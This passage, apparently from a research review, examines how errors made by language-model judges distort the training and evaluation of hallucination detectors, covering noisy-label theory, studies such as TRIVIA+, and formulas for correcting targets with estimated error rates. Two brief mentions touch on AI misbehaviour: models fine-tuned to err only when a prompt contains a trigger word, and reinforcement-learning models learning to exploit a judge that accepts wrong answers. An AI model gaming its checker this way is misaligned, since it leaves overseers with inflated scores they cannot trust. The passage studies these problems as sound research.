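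Later work suggests that a probe can avoid copying errors if its training data leave them out. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes an experiment in which Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned models to make systematic mistakes only when the prompt contained the word "Bob". They trained linear probes only on prompts without "Bob", and the probes could still recover the correct answers on prompts with it. For a hallucination detector, this would mean training only on questions where the judge is reliable, but a developer seldom knows which questions those are. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under supervision of varying quality, telling it how good the supervision is, and then asking it to meet an ideal evaluator's standard once deployed.

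Models trained on faulty labels can also outperform the source of those labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reached when trained on true labels. Adding a training term that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The gains were much smaller in predicting which chatbot responses people would prefer.

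This is compatible with the theory above. Suppose each question has one definite answer and the weak model is wrong on a random 20% of them. The expected labels are then 0.2 and 0.8, and a student that uses a threshold of 0.5 could be right every time. Real weak models do not err at random, but Burns and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may lack the features it would need to imitate a weak model's mistakes. They warn that future models will probably represent human behavior well, which would make human errors easier to imitate. A correctness judge's mistakes may also be easy to imitate if they depend on length and wording. Calibration is also harder to achieve than accuracy, since a student that learned the expected labels in the example would give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 when the correct ones are 0 and 1.

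### What judged labels cannot reveal

A developer might hope to work out a and b from the judged labels themselves. Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates*, prove that this is generally impossible, even for the modest goal of saying whether each answer is more likely right or wrong. Their assumptions are generous to the developer:

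- The amount of judged data is unlimited.
- The judge's error rates do not vary between questions.
- The true overall share of each class is fixed, so every candidate explanation of the data must agree with it.
- With two classes, a + b is less than 1.

Under these assumptions, the judged data determine the best classifier only if there are exactly two classes, each with half of the cases. For a hallucination detector, this means the model's overall error rate would have to be exactly 50%.

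To see why, let r be the overall error rate and m the average target. A question's true error rate is above one half when its expected target exceeds (1 + a − b)/2. Since m = a(1 − r) + (1 − b)r, this cut-off can be rewritten as

(m + a(2r − 1)) / (2r).

If r is 0.5, the term containing a vanishes and the cut-off is simply m. At any other r, the cut-off depends on a, which the developer does not know. Suppose r is 0.20, m is 0.26 and all the expected targets lie between 0.20 and 0.50. At least two judges could have produced these data:

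| | First possible judge | Second possible judge |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate a | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| False acceptance rate b | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Cut-off for "more likely wrong" | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| True error rate behind a target of 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

A question with a target of 0.40 is probably safe if the first judge produced the data and probably unsafe if the second did. More samples per question would not show which judge produced the data.

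Bakshi and Maity also tested the result on simulated data. When the classes were balanced, a method that reweights examples by the share of each label matched a classifier trained on true labels once it had 2,500 examples. When one class made up 35% of the data, a gap remained even with large samples. A developer cannot tell from the noisy labels alone whether the true classes are balanced, and therefore whether the method applies.

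If the judge's error rates are the same for every question, every expected target lies between a and 1 − b, so a can be no higher than the lowest expected target. It equals the lowest one only if the model always answers some question correctly, which we cannot confirm from the judged labels. If the error rates vary between questions, the targets may not even rank the questions correctly by risk, because a high target may mean either that the model often answers that question incorrectly or that the judge often marks correct answers to it as wrong.

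Additional true labels can resolve part of this. Ushio and colleagues study the case where averages of repeated labels are distorted but keep their order. They collect one true label per item and fit a rising curve from the distorted averages to the true labels, which approximately recovers the original probabilities. (When the averages are also noisy, their error bound assumes that probabilities of 0 and 1 are undistorted, which is false for a judge with constant a and b above 0.) But a rising curve never changes the order of its inputs, so it could correct a detector whose scores are all too high but would leave the question with elaborate answers ranked above the riskier question with brief ones.

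## Experiments with wrong labels in training and in testing

A judge's mistakes can affect both the labels used to train a detector and the labels used to test it. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately. It introduced TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers with human labels, and added four sets of partly wrong labels for the same answers.

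### The TRIVIA+ labels

Every question in TRIVIA+ comes with a document. A claim counts as a hallucination if the document contradicts it or does not support it, even if the claim is true. The questions and documents come from five existing datasets, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Three language models wrote the answers: Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a commercial model left unnamed for legal reasons. To find more hallucinations with a limited number of annotators, Chen and colleagues kept only questions where the commercial model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the stored answer. About 35% of the final set is hallucinated.

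Eighteen annotators labeled the answers sentence by sentence, and an answer counted as a hallucination if any sentence was unsupported. The work was difficult because the documents average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six votes per answer. On answers with three independent votes, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.46, so the human labels used as the truth in these experiments must also contain some errors.

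The first set of wrong labels comes from a language model that checked each answer against its document. Its accuracy was 74.9%, hardly below that of a single annotator. The other three sets are simulated:

- "Dissenting worker" labels adopt the verdicts of one or more annotators wherever these differ from the majority.
- "Dissenting label" labels replace randomly chosen final labels with a verdict from someone who disagreed.
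- Random flips reverse labels regardless of what the answer contains.

Chen and colleagues report that 15% of the labels in every set are wrong, but this fits only the simulated sets. The judge is 74.9% accurate, so about 25% of its labels are wrong. Its published precision and recall imply that it falsely rejects about 29% of correct answers and falsely accepts about 18% of hallucinated ones. It marked 47% of the answers as hallucinated, while the annotators marked 35%.

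### Training on wrong labels

The main detector in the training experiment is Mistral-7B, fine-tuned to classify an answer as hallucinated or not, given a document and a question. Chen and colleagues trained a separate version on each set of labels and tested them all on the human labels. They report F1, which is high only if both precision (the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags) are high.

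| Training labels | Share wrong | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | taken as true | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| Language-model judge | 25% | 0.643 | 0.701 |
| Dissenting worker | 15% | 0.638 | 0.698 |
| Dissenting label | 15% | 0.632 | 0.684 |
| Random flips | 15% | 0.631 | 0.732 |

A quarter of the judge's labels were wrong, which lowered the detector's F1 by 0.02. Flagging every answer would score about 0.51, so these errors removed roughly a seventh of the detector's advantage over that baseline.

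The choice of threshold probably hides some of the damage from wrong labels. Chen and colleagues set each detector's threshold to the value that gave the highest F1 on the test set, and they acknowledge that this may make the F1 scores optimistic. If a detector's risk scores are all too high, the threshold moves up with them and F1 does not fall. A judge that rejects 29% of good answers should produce a detector like this. A developer who fixed the threshold in advance would see a larger drop in F1.

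The experiment does not show whether systematic errors do more harm in training than random ones. Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that sample-dependent noise significantly hinders detection, as opposed to random noise, but in their results they report no significant difference between the two, and the table supports this finding. Random flips lowered F1 the most but did not lower accuracy. The judge's labels also contained more errors than the random set, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the kind of error from the effect of the number of errors.

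Two other detectors hardly learn from labels. The few-shot detector is the judge's own prompt with three misclassified examples added. The other is a version of that prompt that Chen and colleagues rewrote with Anthropic's prompt-improvement tool. Wrong labels changed the F1 of these two detectors by at most 0.014.

### Testing on wrong labels

For the second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the detectors on human labels and changed only the labels used for grading.

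| Detector | F1, human labels | F1, judge's labels | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.738 | 0.930 |
| Rewritten prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.718 | 0.913 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.757 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.727 | 0.685 |

The four detectors score within 0.03 of one another on the human labels, but on the judge's labels the few-shot detector appears nearly perfect and leads the fine-tuned one by 0.22.

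This lead comes from errors that the few-shot detector shares with the judge. The detector is wrong on 26.2% of answers and the judge on 25.1%, but they disagree on only 7.0%. Because there are only two possible verdicts, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Both must therefore be wrong on about 22% of answers, and these shared errors make up 88% of the judge's errors. When the judge's labels are treated as the truth, the shared errors count as correct detections. If the two had erred independently, the few-shot detector's measured accuracy would have been about 62%.

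The rewritten prompt shares about as many of the judge's errors. SelfCheckGPT instead samples further answers and checks whether they are consistent with the original. Neither its accuracy nor the fine-tuned detector's rose, but F1 rose for both, at least partly because the judge marks more answers as hallucinated. Flagging every answer as hallucinated would give an F1 of 0.64 on the judge's labels instead of 0.51.

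This also explains why wrong labels had a much larger effect in testing than in training. A detector trained on the judge's labels learns only those of the judge's errors that it can predict from its input, and each of them counts as a mistake when the detector is tested on human labels. When the judge's labels are used for testing, a detector that tends to make the same errors as the judge gets credit for every error they share, even if it was not trained on the judge's labels. The usual practice, which Miftakhova and Zaytsev follow, is to train and test with the same judge, which combines the two effects. Chen and colleagues do not report results for a detector both trained and tested on the judge's labels.

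Random flips in the test labels had the opposite effect. They lowered the few-shot detector's measured accuracy from 0.738 to 0.656 and left every detector with an F1 score between 0.607 and 0.620. The dissenting annotators' labels changed F1 less, by at most 0.06. Chen and colleagues suspect that people disagree mainly about borderline answers, where the detectors are often wrong anyway, while random flips also mislabel easy cases that the detectors get right.

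### Errors that share a cause with the detector's score

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that a detector can benefit from a judge's errors without being built from that judge, as long as both respond to the same property of an answer, such as its length.

Santilli and colleagues begin with the harmless case, where the judge's errors are unrelated to the detector's score among correct answers and among incorrect ones. As in the formula from Charoenphakdee and colleagues, the measured AUROC's distance from 0.5 then shrinks by the same factor for every detector, so the ranking of detectors stays the same as long as the judge does better than chance. If the judge is wrong about only one of the two answers being compared, both are really correct or both are really incorrect, and the detector is equally likely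 to score either one higher. Santilli and colleagues call the measured AUROC "noisy but unbiased" in this case, but by their own derivation only the ranking is unbiased.

The harmful case is when the judge tends to wrongly accept answers the detector is confident in, or wrongly reject answers it is not confident in. Measured AUROC is then higher than it would be if the judge's errors were independent of the detector's confidence, by an amount that varies between detectors. With the opposite correlation, measured AUROC is lower.

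Suppose that 30% of answers are wrong, half of all answers are long, and length has nothing to do with correctness. The judge accepts no wrong answers but rejects half of the correct long ones. These numbers are invented, but the AUROC values follow from them:

| Detector | True AUROC | AUROC on the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flags long answers as risky | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Detects real errors, ignores length | 0.75 | 0.66 |

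The first detector is worthless, but it scores higher because two thirds of the answers the judge accepted are short and two thirds of those it rejected are long. Adding more test questions would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

Santilli and colleagues then looked for this effect in common benchmarks. They graded eight detection methods with seven judges, changing only the judge between comparisons. The graded answers came from four language models and four datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open (Natural Questions without the accompanying passages) and SimpleQA. To find out which judges to trust, they also had four people mark each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. They asked these annotators to decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference, allowing extra detail and ignoring their own knowledge.

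The ranking of the detection methods changed with the judge. Two of the methods only counted the tokens or characters in the answer. They did well when the judge compared words or word vectors, and came last when the judge was a language model. Three of the other methods also moved a great deal in the ranking. One used the probability the model assigned to its whole answer, which is a product of numbers below 1 and so tends to shrink with every added token. ROUGE-L's F-score also falls with length, so a long correct answer gets a low probability and is labeled wrong, which counts as a correct prediction by the method.

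Qwen2.5-72B, a prompted language model, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts, agreed best with the annotators. Next came a version of ROUGE-L that requires every word of the reference to appear in the answer, in order. It is close to the containment part of Miftakhova and Zaytsev's rule and, like that rule, does not penalize length. These three judges gave more stable rankings than the others. Santilli and colleagues recommend using language-model judges where possible, after checking them against human marks. They also warn against using the same language model both as the judge and as part of the detector. The few-shot detector in TRIVIA+ shows how much this overlap can affect results.

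### Detector scores after ROUGE

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports how far published kinds of detectors fall when a better judge grades them. The experiments use Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The first judge is ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3, and the second is GPT-4o mini. For Mistral on NQ-Open, without example answers in the prompt, the detectors' AUROC changed as follows:

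| Detector | What it measures | ROUGE-L | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | how many directions the hidden states spread over | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | spread of several answers' hidden states | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | average improbability of the tokens | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | disagreement in meaning among several answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalized entropy | uncertainty over several answers, adjusted for length | 0.718 | 0.645 |
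| LogDet | spread of one answer's hidden states | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy moved from fourth place to first and perplexity from third to fifth. Perplexity's score fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper describes this as a 45.9% fall, which is the drop divided by the lower score. Divided by the original score, the drop is 31%. Neither percentage is measured relative to chance, which is 0.5. Perplexity's advantage over chance shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

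This was one of the worst cases. On Llama's answers, averaged over the three datasets, perplexity and semantic entropy each gained about 0.01 and length-normalized entropy gained 0.07, while effective rank lost 0.13. A poor judge can therefore understate a detector's ability as well as exaggerate it. Giving the models five example answers narrowed most of the gaps, probably because the form of their answers was then closer to that of the references.

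Answer length again explains much of the difference. Effective rank and EigenScore correlated with answer length at 0.76 to 0.89, and every Mistral answer of more than 100 tokens fell below the ROUGE-L threshold, whether or not it was right. In another test, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers raised a measured AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964, although repetition adds no claims.

Answer length does appear to carry some real signal about hallucination. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, close to the scores of the more elaborate detectors. Models may well ramble when they do not know the answer. But Valjakka and colleagues found that language-model judges also err more often on long answers, so these scores may still partly reflect errors shared by the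 judge and the length measure.

The human check supports the change of judge but also shows its limits. Three volunteers marked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, which the researchers had chosen to include many cases where the two judges disagreed. The published precision, recall and agreement scores match these counts:

| Judge | Correct answers rejected | Incorrect answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
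| ROUGE-L | 100 of 130 (77%) | 3 of 70 (4%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 24 of 130 (18%) | 3 of 70 (4%) |

The sample favors disputed answers, so neither rate applies to ordinary ones. But the gap between the rates is large enough to show that GPT-4o mini is the better judge. GPT-4o mini still makes mistakes, so the column of lower AUROC scores is also estimated with some wrong labels.

### Random flips as a test of robustness

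A detector that performs as well after its labels are corrupted at random may still be unable to cope with a faulty judge. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) concludes from such a result that its Calibrated Entropy Score can cope with one. The score compares the average and maximum token entropy of an answer with a reference distribution, built from answers that a judge has marked as free of hallucinations. Token entropy is high when the language model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

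Villani and colleagues flipped up to half of the labels used to build the reference, in 80 combinations of model and dataset, with 30 repetitions each. The median AUROC fell from 0.6531 to 0.6530. They conclude that language-model judges with 80% to 90% accuracy can supply the labels without meaningful loss.

A simpler explanation is that the detector does not use the information in the labels. Flipping half of the labels at random removes all of that information, and the score stays the same. Villani and colleagues also report a version that ignores labels and builds its reference from all the answers, and its median AUROC is also 0.6531. The reference mainly converts entropies to a common scale, which hardly affects the order of the answers. This detector can therefore be used without labels, but the result does not show how wrong labels affect a probe that learns only from its targets.

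The flips also left the test labels unchanged, and those came from a language model, GPT-4.1 nano. Any error that this judge shares with the entropy score therefore stayed in the measurement. For example, longer answers have more chances to contain a high-entropy token. If the judge wrongly rejects long answers, the detector is scored as correct when it flags them, and flipping the reference labels cannot reveal this.

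Random flips are the easiest kind of label error to handle, even for a detector that depends on its labels, because they give every question the same false rejection and false acceptance rates. In theory, the ranking survives such constant rates as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped. A test with random flips therefore leaves out the errors most likely to cause trouble. A more informative test would flip labels where a real judge makes mistakes, such as on long answers or on correct answers that add a detail. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zhu and colleagues in which BERT, an older language model, withstood random label noise when classifying texts but was quite vulnerable to the errors of automatic labeling. TRIVIA+ did not reproduce this difference in training. In testing, however, random flips lowered the few-shot detector's accuracy by 8 points, while the judge's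 errors raised it by 19, so a developer who had tried only random flips would have wrongly expected the judge's errors to lower it.

### A comparison with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also trains on the verdicts of imperfect checkers, and researchers in that field have run more experiments with wrong verdicts. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models the training process mathematically and predicts that the outcome depends on the sign of J, the checker's discrimination. Random errors slow learning without lowering the model's eventual accuracy if J is positive, but training makes the model worse if J is negative. Experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems, using artificial errors, showed the predicted reversal at J = 0.

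Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on a small set of Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to reverse the test results of all the programs sampled for it. With up to 20% of these groups reversed, the final score stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached with correct results, and at 30% it was about two points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 40%, the score dropped substantially.

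Plesner and colleagues also replaced the real tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. The best score during training was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter checker and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. They do not attribute the gap to systematic errors, because these were single runs and the checkers differed in both the rate and the kind of errors they made. They do point out that their random errors were redrawn each time and so cannot represent the errors a checker makes consistently.

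Training a detector differs from reinforcement learning, in which the model that writes the answers changes in response to the verdicts. If the checker accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, that model can learn to produce more of them, and Rad and colleagues mention that language-model judges are open to such exploitation. The answers behind a detector's soft targets already exist when training starts, so the detector can learn to predict the judge's errors but cannot make them more frequent. The judge's error rates on those answers may be high, but they stay fixed, so a developer can measure them once on a sample.

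### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains a detector on soft targets from a biased judge and then tests it on human labels. The closest ones each cover a part:

| Study | Soft targets | Training labels | Test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev | yes | combined string and similarity rule | the same rule |
| Chen and colleagues | no | language-model judge | human |
| Santilli and colleagues | no | language-model judge or ROUGE-L | seven automated judges |

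Santilli and colleagues' probes are the closest in design to those of Miftakhova and Zaytsev. They are logistic regressions on the hidden state at the end of the answer. Santilli and colleagues trained one version on labels from a language-model judge and another on labels from ROUGE-L. But they trained both on single greedy answers, and they used the 450 human labels to evaluate the judges, not the probes.

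The missing experiment would need few new human labels. A developer could sample ten answers to each training question and have GPT-5 mini judge them twice, once with the support prompt and once with the factual prompt that Valjakka and colleagues tested. GPT-5 mini wrongly rejected 42% of Llama-3-8B's correct answers with the support prompt and 9% with the factual prompt. Two probes trained the same way, one on each set of targets, would then differ only in the judge's bias. For the test set, one human verdict on a random answer to each question would be enough, since that verdict is already unbiased.

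Valjakka and colleagues' 300 human-marked answers from Llama-3-8B could serve as a first test set if the training answers were also sampled at a temperature of 0.7. With 300 answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a modest loss in ranking could go unnoticed. A calibration error would be easier to see. If the theory is right, the probe trained with the support prompt should predict risks of around 0.5 for groups of questions that the model answers wrongly only 20% of the time.

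## Correcting targets with estimated error rates

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can undo the shift they cause. The expected target for a question is t = a + Jp, with J = 1 − a − b. Solving for p, and using the observed share ŷ in place of t, gives a corrected target:

c = (ŷ − a) / (1 − a − b).

Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. The arithmetic is easy, but finding values of a and b that hold for every question is much harder.

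### Why the corrected target is unbiased

If a and b are the true rates for the question and J is not zero, then

E[c] = (E[ŷ] − a) / J = (a + Jp − a) / J = p.

With a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, a share of 0.30 becomes 0.20/0.85, or 0.235. A share of 0 becomes −0.118 and a share of 1 becomes 1.059. An error rate can't be below 0 or above 1, but the proof that the targets are unbiased depends on keeping these values. If the model always answers a question correctly, the judge still rejects a tenth of the answers on average, so some sets of ten contain two or three rejections and get a positive target. About 35% of sets contain no rejections and get −0.118, which brings the average target down to 0.

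Clipping the targets to the range from 0 to 1 removes the negative values and leaves the positive ones. It never moves a single target further from p, but it brings back bias at both ends of the range. For ten samples, the averages are:

| True error rate | Average corrected target | Average after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.041 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.205 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.965 |

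More samples help here, because the shares then vary less. With 100 samples, the clipped average at p = 0 falls to 0.014.

The correction also increases variance. Dividing by J multiplies the variance by 1/J², so the variance of c is t(1 − t)/(NJ²). The table below shows the effect at p = 0.20. The third row uses GPT-5 mini's rates on Llama-3-8B's answers with the support prompt, and the last row uses the rates Fiedler measured for Mistral Large on Gemma 3 12B's biology answers.

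| a | b | J | Typical miss with ten samples | Samples needed to match ten from a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 17 |
| 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 1.50 | 1,400 |

In the second row, the uncorrected target has a typical miss of 0.16, slightly less than the corrected one, so the correction doesn't help for a single question. It helps when a probe learns from thousands of questions, because the noise it adds averages out, while the bias it removes would not.

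### The same correction in the loss

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, corrected the training loss instead of the label. Let L₁ be the loss of a prediction when the answer is truly incorrect and L₀ the loss when it is correct. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) writes out their formula, which in the notation used here replaces the ordinary loss by

- ((1 − a)L₁ − bL₀) / J when the verdict is 1;
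- ((1 − b)L₀ − aL₁) / J when the verdict is 0.

If the answer is incorrect, the verdict is 1 with probability 1 − b and 0 with probability b. Weighting the two expressions by these probabilities and adding them cancels the L₀ terms and leaves L₁, the loss a perfect judge would have produced. If the answer is correct, the L₁ terms cancel instead, leaving L₀.

For cross-entropy, correcting the loss is equivalent to correcting the target. A verdict of 1 has the corrected value (1 − a)/J, or 1.059 in the example, and its corrected loss is 1.059L₁ − 0.059L₀, which is the cross-entropy for a target of 1.059. Averaging the corrected losses over ten verdicts gives the loss on c. With squared error, the two versions differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the probe's output.

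*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that the corrected loss can be negative even when the original loss never is. With cross-entropy, this can disrupt training. For a target of −0.118, the loss falls without limit as the prediction approaches 0, so a flexible probe can keep lowering its loss by making a few predictions more extreme. Using squared error or keeping predictions at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1 avoids this.

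Alternatively, the developer can leave the targets uncorrected and adjust the probe's output before comparing it with them. If the probe outputs q, the developer computes a + Jq and trains that value to match the uncorrected share. This value always lies between a and 1 − b, so the loss stays finite. The expected loss is lowest when a + Jq = t, which means q = p, so the probe's output needs no clipping.

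### Estimating the error rates

*Peer Loss Functions* describes the need to know the error rates as the bottleneck in applying such methods. The rates are usually estimated from a calibration set of answers that both people and the judge have marked. The estimate of a is the share of human-approved answers that the judge rejected, and the estimate of b is the share of human-rejected answers that it accepted.

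Lee and colleagues tested this in simulations with a = 0.10 and b = 0.30. Each run had 1,000 judged answers and a calibration set of 200 answers, half of them correct. They tried 21 values of the true accuracy from 0 to 1 and repeated each 10,000 times. At all but a few values, conventional 95% confidence intervals around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy. The intervals around the corrected score contained it close to 95% of the time.

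Those intervals are wide because they include the uncertainty in a and b. With n judged answers, and m₀ correct and m₁ incorrect answers in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected error rate is approximately

[t(1 − t)/n + (1 − p)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² × b(1 − b)/m₁] / J².

When the true share p is 0.50 in their simulation, the judge's raw share averages 0.40 with a margin of ±0.03, so the interval excludes the true value. The corrected estimate averages about 0.50 with a margin of ±0.10. Three quarters of its variance comes from the calibration set, so judging more answers would narrow the margin only slightly.

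Averaging the 200 human marks would give a margin of 0.07, which is narrower than the corrected estimate's. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if the judge makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate, the correction beats the human marks alone only when that rate is below about 15%, even with unlimited judged answers. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier comparison task. However, a detector needs a target for every training question, and 200 human marks cannot supply those.

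The choice of answers to mark also matters. Lee and colleagues derive an allocation that shortens the interval when both error rates are small:

m₁/m₀ ≈ (share judged incorrect / share judged correct) × √(b/a).

With a = 0.10, b = 0.05 and 27% of answers judged incorrect, 200 marks should cover about 160 correct answers and 40 incorrect ones. A pilot of ten of each first gives rough values of a and b. A developer should not use the judge's verdicts to choose answers for these quotas, because oversampling rejected answers would inflate the estimate of a.

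Some methods estimate the error rates without human marks. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) trains a model on the noisy labels and takes the lowest predicted probability of each label as an error rate. Here, the detector's lowest output would estimate a, and 1 minus its highest output would estimate b. This works only if the language model always answers some recognizable kind of question correctly and another kind incorrectly. If its safest questions have p = 0.10, the detector's lowest output with the example judge is 0.185, nearly twice the true a. Random error tends to make the estimates too low, because the lowest prediction is often too low by chance.

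### From a dataset average to single questions

Lee et al. and Fiedler correct a single number, a model's accuracy over a whole dataset. Correcting thousands of separate targets depends more on the estimates of a and b.

One reason is that every target shares the same calibration error. With 100 correct answers in the calibration set and a true a of 0.10, the estimate has a standard error of 0.03. If the estimate is 0.13, questions with p = 0.20 get an average target of 0.17, and questions with p = 0 get an average target of −0.04. Another calibration set might give an error in the opposite direction, but a developer normally has only one, and adding training questions does not reduce the error.

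The more serious problem is that a and b vary. If the developer uses rates a′ and b′ on a question whose true rates are a and b, the bias left in the corrected target is

[(a − a′)(1 − p) − (b − b′)p] / (1 − a′ − b′).

Zhou and colleagues found that judges without references reject correct answers more often on hard questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the judge rejects 5% of correct answers on the easy ones and 30% on the hard ones. If four fifths of all correct answers are to easy questions, the pooled false rejection rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10.

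| Questions | True error rate | a | b | Expected share | Corrected with pooled rates | Corrected with own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.153 | 0.20 |
| Hard | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.847 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.50 | – | – | 0.525 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The pooled rates correct the dataset average exactly, but they leave the targets for easy questions 0.047 too low and those for hard questions 0.047 too high. Both errors are larger than before the correction, and a developer who checked only the average would miss them.

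Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration set and the new data, provided a and b stay the same. In their simulation, which held test accuracy at 0.5 and varied calibration accuracy from 0.25 to 0.75, the other corrections they compared became biased. This property is essential for single questions, because their error rates range from 0 to 1 whatever the calibration average.

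### Separate rates for groups of answers

Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses. Answers to the same question can fall into different groups, so for soft targets the developer should correct each verdict with its own group's rates and then average the results. Liu writes the corrected loss with error rates that can differ for every input, which amounts to treating each input as its own group. Estimating those rates would require people to mark many answers to each question, and the developer could use those marks directly as the target.

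Estimating a separate rate for each group takes many human marks. Fifty marked answers to hard questions with p = 0.80 include only about ten correct ones. An a of 0.30 estimated from ten answers has a standard error of 0.14, so the group's rate may be less accurate than the pooled one. The developer also has to define groups without looking at the verdicts. For example, if a group contains only questions where the judge accepted all ten answers, its measured a is necessarily 0.

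The targets need to be unbiased only conditional on the detector's input, so the important groups are those that can be distinguished using hidden states, such as groups defined by subject or typical answer length.

### Rates borrowed from another model

A developer who upgrades the answering model may want to reuse the old calibration set. Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, estimating a and b on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and using them to correct the judged accuracy of Gemma 3 12B. The calibration sets held a third of the questions, about 430 in maths and 240 in biology. The judges saw the model's reasoning without its final choice or a reference, which is harder than comparing an answer with a reference. Expressed as error rates, the results for Gemma 3 were:

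| Subject | Judge | True error rate | Share judged incorrect | Corrected with Qwen's rates | Corrected with Gemma's own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

In all four cases, correcting with borrowed error rates gave a worse estimate than not correcting. Mistral Large rejected 25% of Gemma's correct biology answers but 1% of Qwen's. The bias formula above predicts an error of 0.46 from this mismatch, most of the 0.52 that Fiedler observed. Gemma's own rates worked well in maths, but in biology the judges could barely distinguish Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones, and the 95% intervals ran from 0 to 1.

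Borrowed rates also reversed the ranking of two models. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but its corrected score was 33 points lower than Qwen's with Mistral Large as the judge and 22 points lower with Gemma 4. Both confidence intervals excluded zero.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each answering model and the difference between the two values, with its confidence interval. This test can miss a harmful mismatch. In maths, borrowed rates did harm even though the intervals for the difference included zero with both judges. The test also requires human marks for the new model's answers, which removes much of the saving from borrowing rates.

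Judges given a reference can have the same problem. With Valjakka and colleagues' factual prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 9% of Gemma-2-9B's correct answers and 27% of Mistral-7B's. If b is 0.12 for both, Mistral's uncorrected target at p = 0.20 is 0.19 too high on average. Correcting it with Gemma's error rates still leaves it 0.18 too high.

### Fitting an increasing curve

The rising curve described earlier, which converts distorted averages into true rates, does not require a and b to be constant. Isotonic regression fits this curve, and Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) first applied the method to distorted soft labels in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*. For a hallucination detector, the true label for each question would be a human mark on one more answer.

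The algorithm sorts the questions by judged share and finds the non-decreasing sequence closest to the human marks in squared error. Wherever the values decrease, it merges neighbours and gives them their average. For example, five questions with shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and marks of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1 get the values 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. With thousands of questions, the steps become small enough to resemble a curve. All the values lie between 0 and 1, so none need clipping.

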